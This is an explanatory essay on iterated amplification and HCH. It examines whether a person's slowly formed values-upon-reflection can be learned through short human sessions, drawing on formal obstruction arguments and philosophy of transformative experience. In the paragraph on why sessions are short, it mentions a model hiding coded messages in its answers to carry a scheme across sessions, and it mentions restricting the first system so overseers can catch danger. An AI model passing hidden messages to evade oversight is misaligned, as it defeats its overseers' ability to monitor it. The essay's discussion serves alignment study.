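# Whether slow-to-acquire knowledge of human values limits capability amplification

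## What capability amplification is and why its human steps are short

Capability amplification is a proposed method for making an AI system more capable by having a person work with many copies of it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI that does what people want), described it in October 2016. The person splits a hard problem into easier ones, gives those to the copies, and combines their answers into a solution. A new, faster system then learns to produce the same solutions directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new system. Each stretch of human work is short, a day in Christiano's standard example. He suggested from the start that a day with someone may be too short to learn what that person values. If so, the method may be unable to produce some AI systems that people would want.

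Capability amplification is a response to a shortage of training signal. Training a system requires some measure of how well it is doing. This is easy to get when a game of Go has a winner or a person can say whether a picture shows a cat. It is harder to get for transit planning, the example used in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). Human judgments of a proposed network may be far from the best possible, and evidence from real networks takes ten years to arrive. Training the system to imitate planners would limit it to their skill, and rewarding it for plans that look good to them would produce plans that look good, whether or not they are. Christiano therefore tried to define a step that turns any given system into a somewhat better one, instead of defining a good system directly.

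### Salt, sugar and a better policy

A policy is a rule that maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. For a system that answers questions, the observation is the question and the action is the answer. Capability amplification uses a policy A many times, with human help, to carry out a better policy, written A⁺.

In Christiano's worked example, A answers "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble. A person with access to A then has twenty seconds to do better. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and A says to measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a liter of water, and A answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt, and this reply is A⁺'s answer.

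Every fact in the answer came from A, and the person contributed the choice of questions and one division. This is slower, since a single answer now takes three calls to A plus some human thought, but the method can be extremely inefficient at this stage. Christiano imagines an A that runs in one second and an A⁺ that takes all day.

The arrangement of copies can be simpler or far more elaborate than this. In one minimal version, a copy of A spends its whole run writing a hint for a second copy, so the second copy's response has twice as much thinking behind it. In more elaborate versions, a leading copy asks other copies questions, those copies call on further copies, and all of them read and write a shared memory. The human can step in at any point, and can ignore A and work from scratch where A is no use. Christiano uses H to mean the human's input-output behaviour within one session,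 together with whatever tools the human has available.

### Amplify, distill, repeat

A⁺ is too slow for most uses. Distillation addresses this by training a fast model to behave like A⁺, so that a person can then amplify the fast model. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) summarizes the procedure in one line of pseudocode, which repeatedly replaces A with the distilled version of H working with A.

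The loop can begin with an empty policy, which outputs nothing whatever the question. A person with this helper has to do all the work alone, so the first amplified policy is H, a person with ordinary tools and a day to spend. A model learns to imitate H. In the next round, H can delegate to many fast copies of the model, and the next model learns to imitate the whole team. Cotra illustrates this with a personal assistant. One copy finds a time for the client's meetings, another orders lunch, another balances the budget, and the human who coordinates them makes better decisions than any unaided assistant could.

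Distillation usually loses some of the system's ability because the fast model copies the slow team imperfectly. Chi Nguyen (2020) explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that a round is worth running only when amplification adds more ability than distillation takes away.

A very similar loop had already worked for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and then searched again with the better network. Go's rules determine who won, but Christiano's loop has no such outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human splits up questions and combines the replies, so what the human knows matters a great deal.

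Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the system is given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the shuffle. The problem can be halved by asking where the item is after half the repetitions, then where an item starting from there would be after the same number again. The system learned the five tasks from between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions each, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written program did the splitting and no human took part, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

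The first amplified policy is H alone, and the second is H working with copies of the first, so the second is a pattern of calls to H. Every later policy is also a pattern of calls to H, with the number of calls growing exponentially. Distillation makes the pattern fast and ideally adds nothing to it. In this idealised picture, the final system learns about a person's values only through H, one session at a time.

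### HCH, the ideal that the loop approximates

The end point is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it using a person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree.

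Readers of the post asked how this process ever stops. It can stop if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions. For example, a Hugh given a mathematical conjecture might ask other Hughs to prove three lemmas that would settle it, and a Hugh given one of the lemmas might just prove it. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the process never stops and no work gets done. Christiano conceded in the comments that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition permits more than one solution, and some of those could be bad.

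HCH serves as a standard, not as something anyone can build. Christiano called it the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what the person would conclude with vastly more thought than one person can give. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) warns against the common misreading that a trained model would contain an HCH. Zhu explains that distilled models can think in any way at all, and that the resemblance to HCH appears only while a team of copies is dividing up a task.

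One commenter proposed a modest tree of ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and puts ten questions to the level below. The whole tree does about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years, although no Hugh in it thinks for longer than a day.

### What today's training has in common with it

Parts of the loop are now familiar practice. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that developers might train language models as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, by letting a model think for longer than usual, teaching it to reach the same answers without the extra thinking, and repeating. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) does something close to this by training a model on its own refined answers. In its analysis, the benefit of further refinement shrinks to zero as the model nears a limit, much as Christiano expected repeated amplification to settle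 at a fixed point. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the teacher in current distillation is sometimes the same model as the student, but with better material in its context.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that also branches, in which a model hands parts of a long input to further model runs. The paper reports collecting 2,250 candidate runs from a large model using this method, filtering them, and training a model one-sixtieth the size on those that remained. This is a round of amplification and distillation, except that the trained model is smaller than the original and was not then amplified itself.

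Other methods share little with capability amplification beyond vocabulary. The "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in *SAGE-32B* (2026) takes its five million worked examples from a larger model, so the model learns to copy a stronger model rather than an amplified version of itself. According to *Didactic to Constructive* (2026), today's reasoning models get their ability primarily from rewards for correct final answers. That works where there is an answer key, but there is none for what a person values. Christiano's loop puts a human inside each amplification step to handle this kind of question.

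### Why a session lasts a day or less

The session limit, N, is the longest time the procedure consults any one copy of the human. One day is a somewhat arbitrary value that Christiano picked for concreteness. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he suggested eight hours as a realistic limit for answering a question.

The reason for having a limit at all is less arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the scheme, reports in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) that the training needs many labelled cases, each a record of what a person did given a particular input, and that people who each work for a month would produce too few. The hardest of the toy problems from 2018 took 24,000 decompositions. At one day each, those would take one person about 66 years; at a month each, they would take 2,000 years. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need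 far more examples than their toy ones did.

The usual account is that human steps are kept short mainly to save people's time. A project that needs a billion examples can more easily collect ones that take ten minutes of thought each than ones that take a thousand days each. A session only has to be long enough for the person to read the background material and then do some real thinking.

A time limit is a weak safeguard on its own. A model could carry a scheme from one session into the next by hiding coded messages in its answers, and the protection against that has to come from training the model only to answer the question in front of it. Short sessions still provide some safety. Zhu describes restricting how long the first system in the loop may reflect, so that it stays too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognise. Nguyen describes a related precaution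 in which each copy sees only a small piece of the available information, in the hope that any input able to corrupt a copy is long and complicated. Short sessions have the side effect of helping with this too, because they limit how much anyone can read.

If cost is the main reason N is short, a rich project could raise it by paying for week-long sessions, or for a few month-long ones on the questions that most need them. But N would still be finite, and anything that takes longer than N to learn still wouldn't fit in a session.

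### The question about values

Christiano raised the problem in an appendix on knowledge about humans. Human values are complex, and a questioner who has only a day with a person may find it impossible to work out what that person values, however clever the questioner is. Finding out may require long reflection by the person, neuroscience, or some other process that takes longer than a day.

The remark about cleverness matters because amplification makes the questioner smarter with every round. That would be enough for the salt and sugar question, because the facts existed and someone only had to ask for them in the right order. But a person's considered view on, say, how much animal suffering matters may not exist yet. A brilliant interviewer can ask better questions about it, and may guess well where the person's thinking is heading, but cannot collect an answer that the person would reach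 only after years of reading, argument and experience.

Christiano called this a possible obstruction, meaning a barrier between the policies that amplification can reach and those it cannot. He did not think it was an important one, because an AI with only a basic grasp of human preferences could keep its users in control and learn the rest later.

The barrier exists and matters only if four things are true. The knowledge must be slow to acquire. It must be available only from the human, not from books, records or brain scans prepared beforehand. It must be impossible to replace a long session with short ones, however many there are and however well they are organised. And an AI that lacks the knowledge must be seriously worse as a result.

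## When missing knowledge counts as an obstruction

A gap in knowledge is an obstruction only if no amount of amplification would close it. An assistant that doesn't know the name of a client's dentist can ask, so that gap is not an obstruction. Christiano made this idea precise in *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which republishes his October 2016 post.

### Reachable policies and the barriers between them

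The definitions use a class of policies, 𝒜, that a project can run efficiently, for example everything a ten-layer neural network can do. They also use a ranking of policies, where A ⪰ B means that the people judging are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they think might arise in practice.

A policy C is reachable from A in one step if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C (A⁺ ⪰ C). It is reachable in several steps if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from A to C and each policy, once amplified, is at least as good as the next. A⁺ itself is usually far too slow to belong to 𝒜. After each amplification, distillation therefore has to replace A⁺ with a fast policy that A⁺ matches or beats, and that policy is amplified next. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy ∅.

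An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set and a higher set, where amplifying a policy from the lower set never produces one that matches a policy in the higher set. A score can also define an obstruction. If amplification cannot raise a policy's score past some threshold, the policies below the threshold form the lower set and those above it form the higher set.

Reachability and obstruction are duals. A policy C is unreachable from ∅ exactly when some obstruction has ∅ in its lower set and C in its higher set. The proof is short in both directions:

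- Suppose there is such an obstruction. Any chain from ∅ to C starts in the lower set and ends in the higher one, so one of its steps must cross over. The obstruction rules out every such step, so there is no chain.
- Suppose C is unreachable. Put ∅ and everything reachable from it in the lower set, and everything else in the higher set. If amplifying a policy in the lower set could match one in the higher set, that second policy would be reachable and would already be in the lower set. So no step crosses over, and the division is an obstruction.

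Failure to reach a policy proves very little, because there may be a chain that nobody has found. An obstruction shows that no such chain exists, at least for that method of amplification. Christiano wanted research to end with both a method that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that the method can reach no others. The session limit is part of the method, so an obstruction for one-day sessions may not hold for week-long ones.

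### Every round consults the same H

Amplifying ∅ gives ∅⁺, a computation that calls only H. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls H and ∅⁺. But one can replace each call to ∅⁺ with the instructions for ∅⁺, which call only H, so ∅⁺⁺ is also a computation that calls only H. The same substitution works for every later round. However many calls there are, all of them are sessions with the same H, under the same time limit.

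In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that the weak policy can't be what makes amplification promising. If a weak policy were enough to build a stronger one efficiently, a project could start with a neural network with random weights and repeat the step. Shah put more hope in the large amounts of time and computation that the method allows.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version of the substitution argument. The theorem covers a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its rewriting procedure, and can consult a fixed source of answers. However often the program revises itself, the finished process can decide only questions that some ordinary program with the same source could decide. A new source of answers can extend this range, even if the program only passes questions to it. Lu adds that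 the theorem does not limit practical improvement, since a program can become much faster and more useful within the same range.

Repeating many short sessions can add a great deal of computing power. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger shows how an idealised tree of human copies could run a long computer calculation. Each copy receives a description of the machine's current state, carries out one step by rule, and passes the result to the next copy. If the copies exchange only messages of reasonable length, they can solve at least every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (an amount that grows polynomially with the length of the question). If their messages can also point to text stored elsewhere, they can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all. These results assume perfect training and people who follow the rules without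 mistakes. The added computing power doesn't help if the missing item is a fact about the person that no calculation contains.

More sessions can also average out noise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer, which can vary at random each time. If someone is right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of many independent answers is very likely to be right. If the person's first reaction is usually wrong, a majority vote makes the wrong answer more certain. The model also limits the length of a question, much as N limits the length of a session, although its limit can grow with the size of the problem.

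Christiano expects the sequence ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺ and so on to converge, under some technical assumptions, to a fixed point called Ω, which further amplification would not change. Ω is very similar to HCH. No computer could run it, but it has a short description in terms of H. The method cannot do anything that Ω cannot do, so researchers can look for obstructions by studying Ω instead of following the loop round by round.

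In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes a case where the fixed point would be disappointing. He imagines a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then continues running the network from there. This helps only while extra steps keep improving the play. If the original network would level off, its successors will too, because nothing outside the loop scores their moves.

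There may also be more than one fixed point, as Christiano accepted for HCH. A commenter gave the example of an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it, which makes a tree full of that answer stable. Having several fixed points is a serious problem for anyone who wants Ω to be good, but it doesn't help Ω learn facts that H never reveals. Two people who behave identically in every short session have the same set of fixed points, so choosing among those points can't distinguish them.

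### A function too slow to ask about

Christiano's example of an obstruction uses a person whose brain stores a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. A questioner can learn the function's value on a string only by feeding the person the string's bits, one per second, after which the person says the answer. A session lasts N seconds, not counting the time needed to speak the answer.

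When N = 3, there are two one-bit strings, four two-bit strings and eight three-bit strings, so short sessions can reveal 14 values. No session is long enough to reveal the value of any of the 16 four-bit strings.

Amplification can't get around this. Suppose a second function, g, agrees with f on all 14 short strings but differs from it on 0110. A person with g in their head behaves exactly like the person with f in every three-second session. Every amplified policy is a computation whose only information about the person comes from these sessions, so it runs identically for both people and gives the same answer for 0110, which must be wrong for one of them. This holds however intelligent the questioner is and however many sessions there are.

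The same reasoning applies to all 16 values at once. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to fill them in, and because f is random, all of them remain equally likely after any short session. A policy that guesses will get eight right on average and has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right.

The limit is on the length of each session, so running more sessions doesn't help. A billion three-second sessions would take about 95 years of the person's time and reveal none of the 16 values, while sixteen four-second sessions would reveal them all in just over a minute. Writing down the first three bits and giving the note to a fresh copy of the person doesn't help either, because the copy would need three seconds just to take them in. Raising N to four only moves the barrier, since there are then 32 five-bit strings to guess.

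Christiano's own proof differs slightly in that the lower set contains every policy that someone could carry out with access to f on strings of length N. The person in a session also uses only these values of f, so amplifying a policy in the lower set gives another policy in that set. A policy that needs f on a longer string must therefore be in the higher set.

This version has a loophole. 𝒜 may contain a policy with a built-in table that happens to match all 16 four-bit values. That policy runs without access to f, so the definition puts it in the lower set even though it gives the right answers. Lu supplies the distinction that closes the loophole. For any finite list of answers, some program contains that list, but a learner who starts without the answers cannot tell which program that is. The comparison between f and g avoids the problem because it concerns what the procedure can find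 out. It is an instance of a simple result Lu proves, that no rule can always be right if two situations give it the same information but require different answers.

The example is artificial, but current research on scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) often treats people in a similar way. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) represents human judgement as a function whose inner workings nobody can see, and looks for guarantees that hold for any such function, including a random one. A real person's values are surely much less random than f, so a good model could often guess them from shorter conversations. The proof rules out certainty about the longer strings, but it rules out good guesses only because f's outputs on short strings are no evidence of its outputs on long ones.

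### Objections to the definitions

Readers of Christiano's post found several problems with the definitions. Shah pointed out that ⪰ is only a partial order, so some pairs of policies have no ranking. For example, one policy might give better medical answers while another gives better legal answers, so neither is at least as good as the other in every situation. The post informally describes a chain in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. By that wording, the legal policy is no better than the medical one because it isn't better everywhere, yet the medical policy still can't replace it. Shah corrected the wording to require the amplified policy to be at least as good as the next policy in the chain, which the formal definition already does.

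Obstructions also arise easily under a partial order. Suppose a policy knows the value of f on 0110 and is useless for everything else. If a question about 0110 might arise in practice, no policy limited to short sessions can reliably match this policy in every situation, so it belongs to the higher set. A policy in the higher set therefore isn't necessarily better overall, and an obstruction can exist without being worth worrying about.

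A commenter called Hoagy suggested comparing policies by their average performance over the situations that people expect. This makes it possible to rank almost any two policies, but Hoagy noted that it is a much weaker standard. Suppose one question in a hundred depends on a four-bit string. A policy that guesses those answers loses only half a percentage point of accuracy and may easily make that up on other questions. The obstruction may then not show up in the average, even though the policy still doesn't know the string.

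The two standards can give very different results. In one set of Lu's simulations, a learner asked a teacher about an unknown rule, and 99 percent of the cases came from a familiar subset. The learner could stop consulting the teacher in about 91 percent of trials if it only had to keep its error rate below 2 percent, but in about 5 percent if it had to wait until randomly arriving cases had settled every possible answer. Whether a low average error rate is good enough depends on what happens in the rare cases, so it would be a poor standard for rare moral decisions with very large consequences.

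Chris Leong's objection concerns the step down from A⁺ to a fast policy. The definition allows a project to choose any policy in 𝒜 that A⁺ matches or beats, and a worse policy may amplify better. For example, a policy that answers slightly less well but explains its reasoning might be more useful to the person working with it. So a chain may exist only because of a lucky choice along the way, and Leong saw no tractable way to make that choice. Hoagy added that there are exponentially many candidates.

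Shah explained why the definition nevertheless has to allow these steps. Under a simpler definition, C would be reachable from A if repeatedly amplifying A eventually produced a policy that matched C. But then B could be reachable from A, and C from B, without C being reachable from A, because B might amplify better than the stronger policy reached from A. The duality with obstructions would no longer hold. Allowing any step down restores it, but also means that some policies count as reachable even though nobody would know how to reach them.

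A commenter called rmoehn raised a fourth problem, which is that the definition seems circular. Christiano hoped that finding an obstruction would lead researchers to ask whether they could define good behaviour for the policies in the higher set. But they can't say which policies belong there without a standard of good behaviour. rmoehn suggests reading the definition as an instruction to amplify until progress stops and call all the remaining policies the higher set, while admitting that nobody knows what those policies look like.

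This causes no problem for f, because the example stipulates that there are right answers. It is more of a problem for values, because the ranking depends on how happy people are with each policy, and the missing knowledge concerns what they would think after long reflection. A policy that acted on their later views might look worse to them today. Placing it in the higher set requires judging it by a standard they don't yet have.

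These objections weaken claims that a policy is reachable more than claims that it isn't. Leong's lucky choices are a reason to doubt that a project will find a chain, but in the example of f no choice helps, since every available policy came from the same short sessions. The comparison between f and g uses the ranking only in its last step, where it counts a wrong answer as worse than a right one. The result about information still holds. If two people would behave identically in every permitted session, and there is no other evidence about them, no amount of amplification can reveal how they differ. The objections leave open whether human values are like this, and whether the difference matters.

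### The argument in four premises

The four conditions behind the worry about values can be stated more exactly as the premises of an argument. A person's "values-upon-reflection" are what they would consider good after adequate thought, learning and experience.

1. Nobody can learn a person's values-upon-reflection in any session of length N.
2. H is the only source of this knowledge.
3. What no short session reveals, no combination of short sessions reveals.
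4. A policy without this knowledge is seriously worse than one that has it.

The first and third premises imply that no arrangement of sessions yields the knowledge, and the second rules out every other way of getting it, so policies that have the knowledge are unreachable. The fourth implies that people have reason to care about this loss. A critic needs to refute only one of the four premises to defeat the argument.

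The first premise is about time, so showing that knowledge is private isn't enough to establish it. Lu describes a person who secretly picks one of two goals. Nobody else can work out which, but the person can reveal it in a single truthful message, so a short session is enough for such secrets. The premise requires knowledge that the person doesn't yet have and can't produce by the end of the day. It also depends on N, and could be true for an hour but false for a month.

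Lu's example also shows that the second premise, exclusive access, fails if anything else reveals which goal the person picked, such as a diary or an earlier purchase, because a message from the person is then no longer necessary. Lu treats exclusive access as an assumption to check in each setting. It doesn't follow from any general limit on what computers can do. Tools the person can use during a session already count as part of H, so the premise concerns sources that reach the AI separately, including what a model learned before amplification began.

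The third premise holds for f because f is random, but it can fail for functions with more structure. One of Lu's examples is a rule that labels whole numbers using a fixed subset of their last three binary digits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the digits in that subset are 1s. The subset is unknown, and no single answer is enough to identify it, but the labels of 1, 2 and 4 together determine the label of every whole number. Not every set of three questions is enough, since asking about 3, 5 and 6 leaves two possible rules. The questioner also has to know in advance that the rule has this form. If people's considered values follow from simpler judgments in some comparably orderly way, many short sessions might determine them even though no single session could.

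Christiano thinks something like this is likely. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He was less sure about cases such as writing a general relativity textbook when none of the writers has time to learn the subject. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related difficulty in current oversight methods, which assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly. Experts will probably still disagree about some subtasks. Splitting up the work still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true of difficult alignment research is an open question.

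The fourth premise is the only one not about access to information, and the one Christiano rejected most firmly. How much is lost depends on what the missing bits encode. An AI could also acquire the knowledge late, so "seriously worse" has to cover harm done before then as well as any lasting ignorance.

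## What it means to know what a person values

The first premise, that no session of length N can reveal a person's values-upon-reflection, assumes that those values already exist. For the random function f, this was true by stipulation, since its value for 0110 was in the person's brain all along. Philosophers disagree about how far it is true of human values.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a real example of a slow question. He had struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. Parenthood would leave less time for friends, which he would dislike given his current values. But some of his friends had come to value time with a new child more than time with their old friends, and he thought his own values might change in the same way to suit life as a parent. An interviewer could learn all this in an hour and still not know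 whether he should adopt.

### What people say, what they choose and what they would conclude

A stated preference is what a person says they want. Interviewers can collect stated preferences quickly, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were identical.

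A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. AI researchers often make this inference with a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that someone picks option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). U(c) is the benefit the person can expect from c, and β measures how reliably they pick what is best for them. They choose at random if β is zero and almost always pick the best option if β is large. An observer who sees enough choices can use the model to infer U. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains and criticises this model.

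However, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. The same choices therefore fit both a person who pursues what they want and a person who wants the opposite and consistently acts against it. Tan and colleagues cite a result showing that a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second person. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

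People's choices reflect addiction, fads and social pressure as well as their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. Their choices look the same whether they come from the person's own ambition or from other people's pressure.

Someone might say they want children because their family expects it, but keep putting it off because they're afraid. Neither their words nor their choices settle what they value. Values-upon-reflection are meant to settle it, but they depend on the person's reflection being "adequate", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as adequate.

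### Full information and extrapolated volition

Philosophers have tried to define "adequate" for the related question of what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds up their answer in stages. The simplest theory is that something is good for me if I desire it. This fails if I want to take a drug without knowing its long-term effects. A better theory uses what I would desire if I knew all about the drug. But I would also need to know the alternatives, understand what I had learned and reason properly about it. For some choices, I would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside.

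In 1979, Richard Brandt built a version of utilitarianism on the idea of an imaginary "fully informed self", according to *Against utilitarianism*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Brandt defined utility as the degree to which things satisfy this self's desires.

However, a fully informed self may want things that are no use to the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The informed self wants a hard problem to work on, which would do nothing for the labourer. Information can also remove a desire that the actual person ought to have. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author, also on LessWrong, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up.

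Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what their informed self, thinking about the person's actual situation, would want them to want. Shemmer objects that this leaves out how the adviser should adapt its own desires to someone else's circumstances. Being fully informed doesn't make an adviser benevolent. Requiring benevolence would make the theory circular, because benevolence involves a wish to promote the person's good, which is what the theory is meant to define.

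Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. He called it coherent extrapolated volition and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The AI would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky explains how this might work for one person. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates what they ultimately want from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the corrected model predicts that they would choose water.

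This works in the bleach example because the person's wish for water stays the same throughout. It is much less clear what stays the same when someone wonders whether to become a parent. Yudkowsky grants that turning a messy model of human decisions into coherent advice is not trivial.

In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then suggests judging actions the same way. Judging a whole world might take so much thought that the people doing it would become very different from who they are now, while actions are "close to home". The reflection also only needs to be as wise as the AI it guides, since consequences the AI can't foresee can't affect what it does.

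Elsewhere, Christiano uses "actual preferences" to mean whatever preferences he would most want an AI to satisfy. He doesn't define these as the result of reflection, because any particular process could go wrong, for example by making him selfish in a way that he now rejects. He claims that some idealised process of reflection is the best way to capture them that anyone can hope to find, since the process could include any better method someone had.

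The claim is hard to refute and gives little guidance because it implies that a good process would use every good method without specifying which methods are good. It also sets no time limit, so a process that needed a hundred years would still qualify, and the first premise would then be true for any N feasible for a project.

### Answers that wait on an argument

An answer may come slowly because the person has a lot of thinking to do. Suppose someone believes the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. This belief implies that if everyone alive is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony makes the world better. Many people would give up the belief, or at least amend it, once they saw this.

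If an objection would change this person's mind, that is already a fact about them today. They might take years to come across the objection on their own, but a clever questioner can raise it in five minutes. Longer arguments may not fit into a day, but their conclusions depend on what the person already accepts and how they weigh it. A questioner who has learned this can work out much of the rest alone. Amplification should be good at that kind of reasoning, so the first premise, that knowledge of human values is slow to acquire, is weakest here.

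Some arguments don't reach an answer, though. Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose he rates life without a child at 6 out of 10 and expects to keep doing so. He rates life as a parent at 4 now, but would rate it at 9 if he became one. If the later self gets weight w and the present self gets 1 − w, adopting scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, which is 4 + 5w, and not adopting scores 6. The answer therefore depends on w, and he should adopt if it is above 0.4.

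The sum is easy to compute once w is set. Pettigrew's other convictions may imply a weight, which a good questioner could then find. If they don't, he has to decide how much his later self counts. The sum also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from the other. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work started much of the current debate about such choices, doubts that people can make this comparison reliably.

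### Answers that wait on an experience

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can know what having a child will be like for them until they have one. She compares a person without children to Mary, the neuroscientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like.

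The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An epistemically transformative experience teaches the person something they couldn't have learned otherwise, and a personally transformative one changes their core preferences or life goals. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is only epistemically transformative, while having a child is usually both.

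Paul concludes that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, because they can't assign even a rough value to the outcome. More cautious methods don't help, since choosing the option with the least bad worst case still requires knowing how bad each case is. If Paul is right, a prospective parent can't tell a questioner how they will value parenthood, whether the questioning lasts a day or a month.

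Other philosophers think people know more than this. The encyclopedia reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) adds that people are similar enough to learn from how things turned out for others, and that parents deciding on a second child already know what having the first was like. Paul replies that looking after other people's children is a different kind of experience. If it were similar enough to teach someone what parenthood is like, they would already have had the transformative experience.

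A person can also choose well without knowing what an experience is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports aren't choosing based on what the experience will be like for them, and that an authentic choice requires them to value the experience for themselves.

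That is a reasonable worry about how people should run their own lives, but it matters less for whether an adviser can know what someone would value. An adviser needs to know only whether this person would be glad to be a parent, not how parenthood feels, and Paul allows that this may be knowable in principle. She describes the obstacle as a limit on what people can find out in practice, and grants in a footnote that someone with a completed science might be able to predict which beliefs and desires an experience would cause.

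So there is plausibly already a fact about how a person would react to having a child, much as there is a fact about whether they are allergic to a food they have never eaten. Asking them won't reveal it, however clever the questions. This is the closest ordinary life comes to the function f, except that other people's reactions to having a child are evidence about how this person would react.

That evidence has limits. Sarah Moss, whose argument the encyclopedia also describes, imagines that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't conclude that their own chance is 50 percent. With an experience as varied as parenthood, people may not know which group they belong to, or even which groups matter.

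### Values that a person has to grow into

In other cases the person is trying to become someone who cares about something, rather than waiting to find out how they will react. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music she doesn't yet enjoy. The student has a vague sense that there is something worth loving and is working towards a clearer one. Questioning her wouldn't uncover a hidden love of the music, because she doesn't have one.

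Callard thinks that becoming a parent is often like this too, a long process of learning to care rather than a single decision. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, also argue that many transformative experiences are gradual. The encyclopedia's example is a long relationship. Having coffee with someone isn't transformative, and neither is having dinner with them afterwards, but after some decades the two people's plans and priorities have changed.

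An interviewer can learn a good deal about an aspiration. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything, but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance about right, will gradually change him. He could explain all of that in ten minutes. But he can't say exactly what balance he will eventually think best, because it doesn't exist yet and depends on how often he sees Gail and who else he meets.

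Giang's later values depend partly on what other people do, including the adviser, so even a perfect prediction of his life would not make those values a fact independent of the adviser. If the adviser recommends more time with Gail, Giang ends up with one set of values, and if it recommends a serious book, he may end up with another. The adviser can forecast both outcomes, but the forecasts don't establish which set he ought to have, and its recommendation helps determine which set he gets.

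Even asking people questions can change what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, and that choosing something can make people like it more, especially if their initial preference was weak. A long series of sessions about whether to adopt might therefore create some of the preferences it was meant to record.

### Whether one judge can compare every life

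Full-information theories require an adviser who knows what each possible life is like. In two papers from the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could know this.

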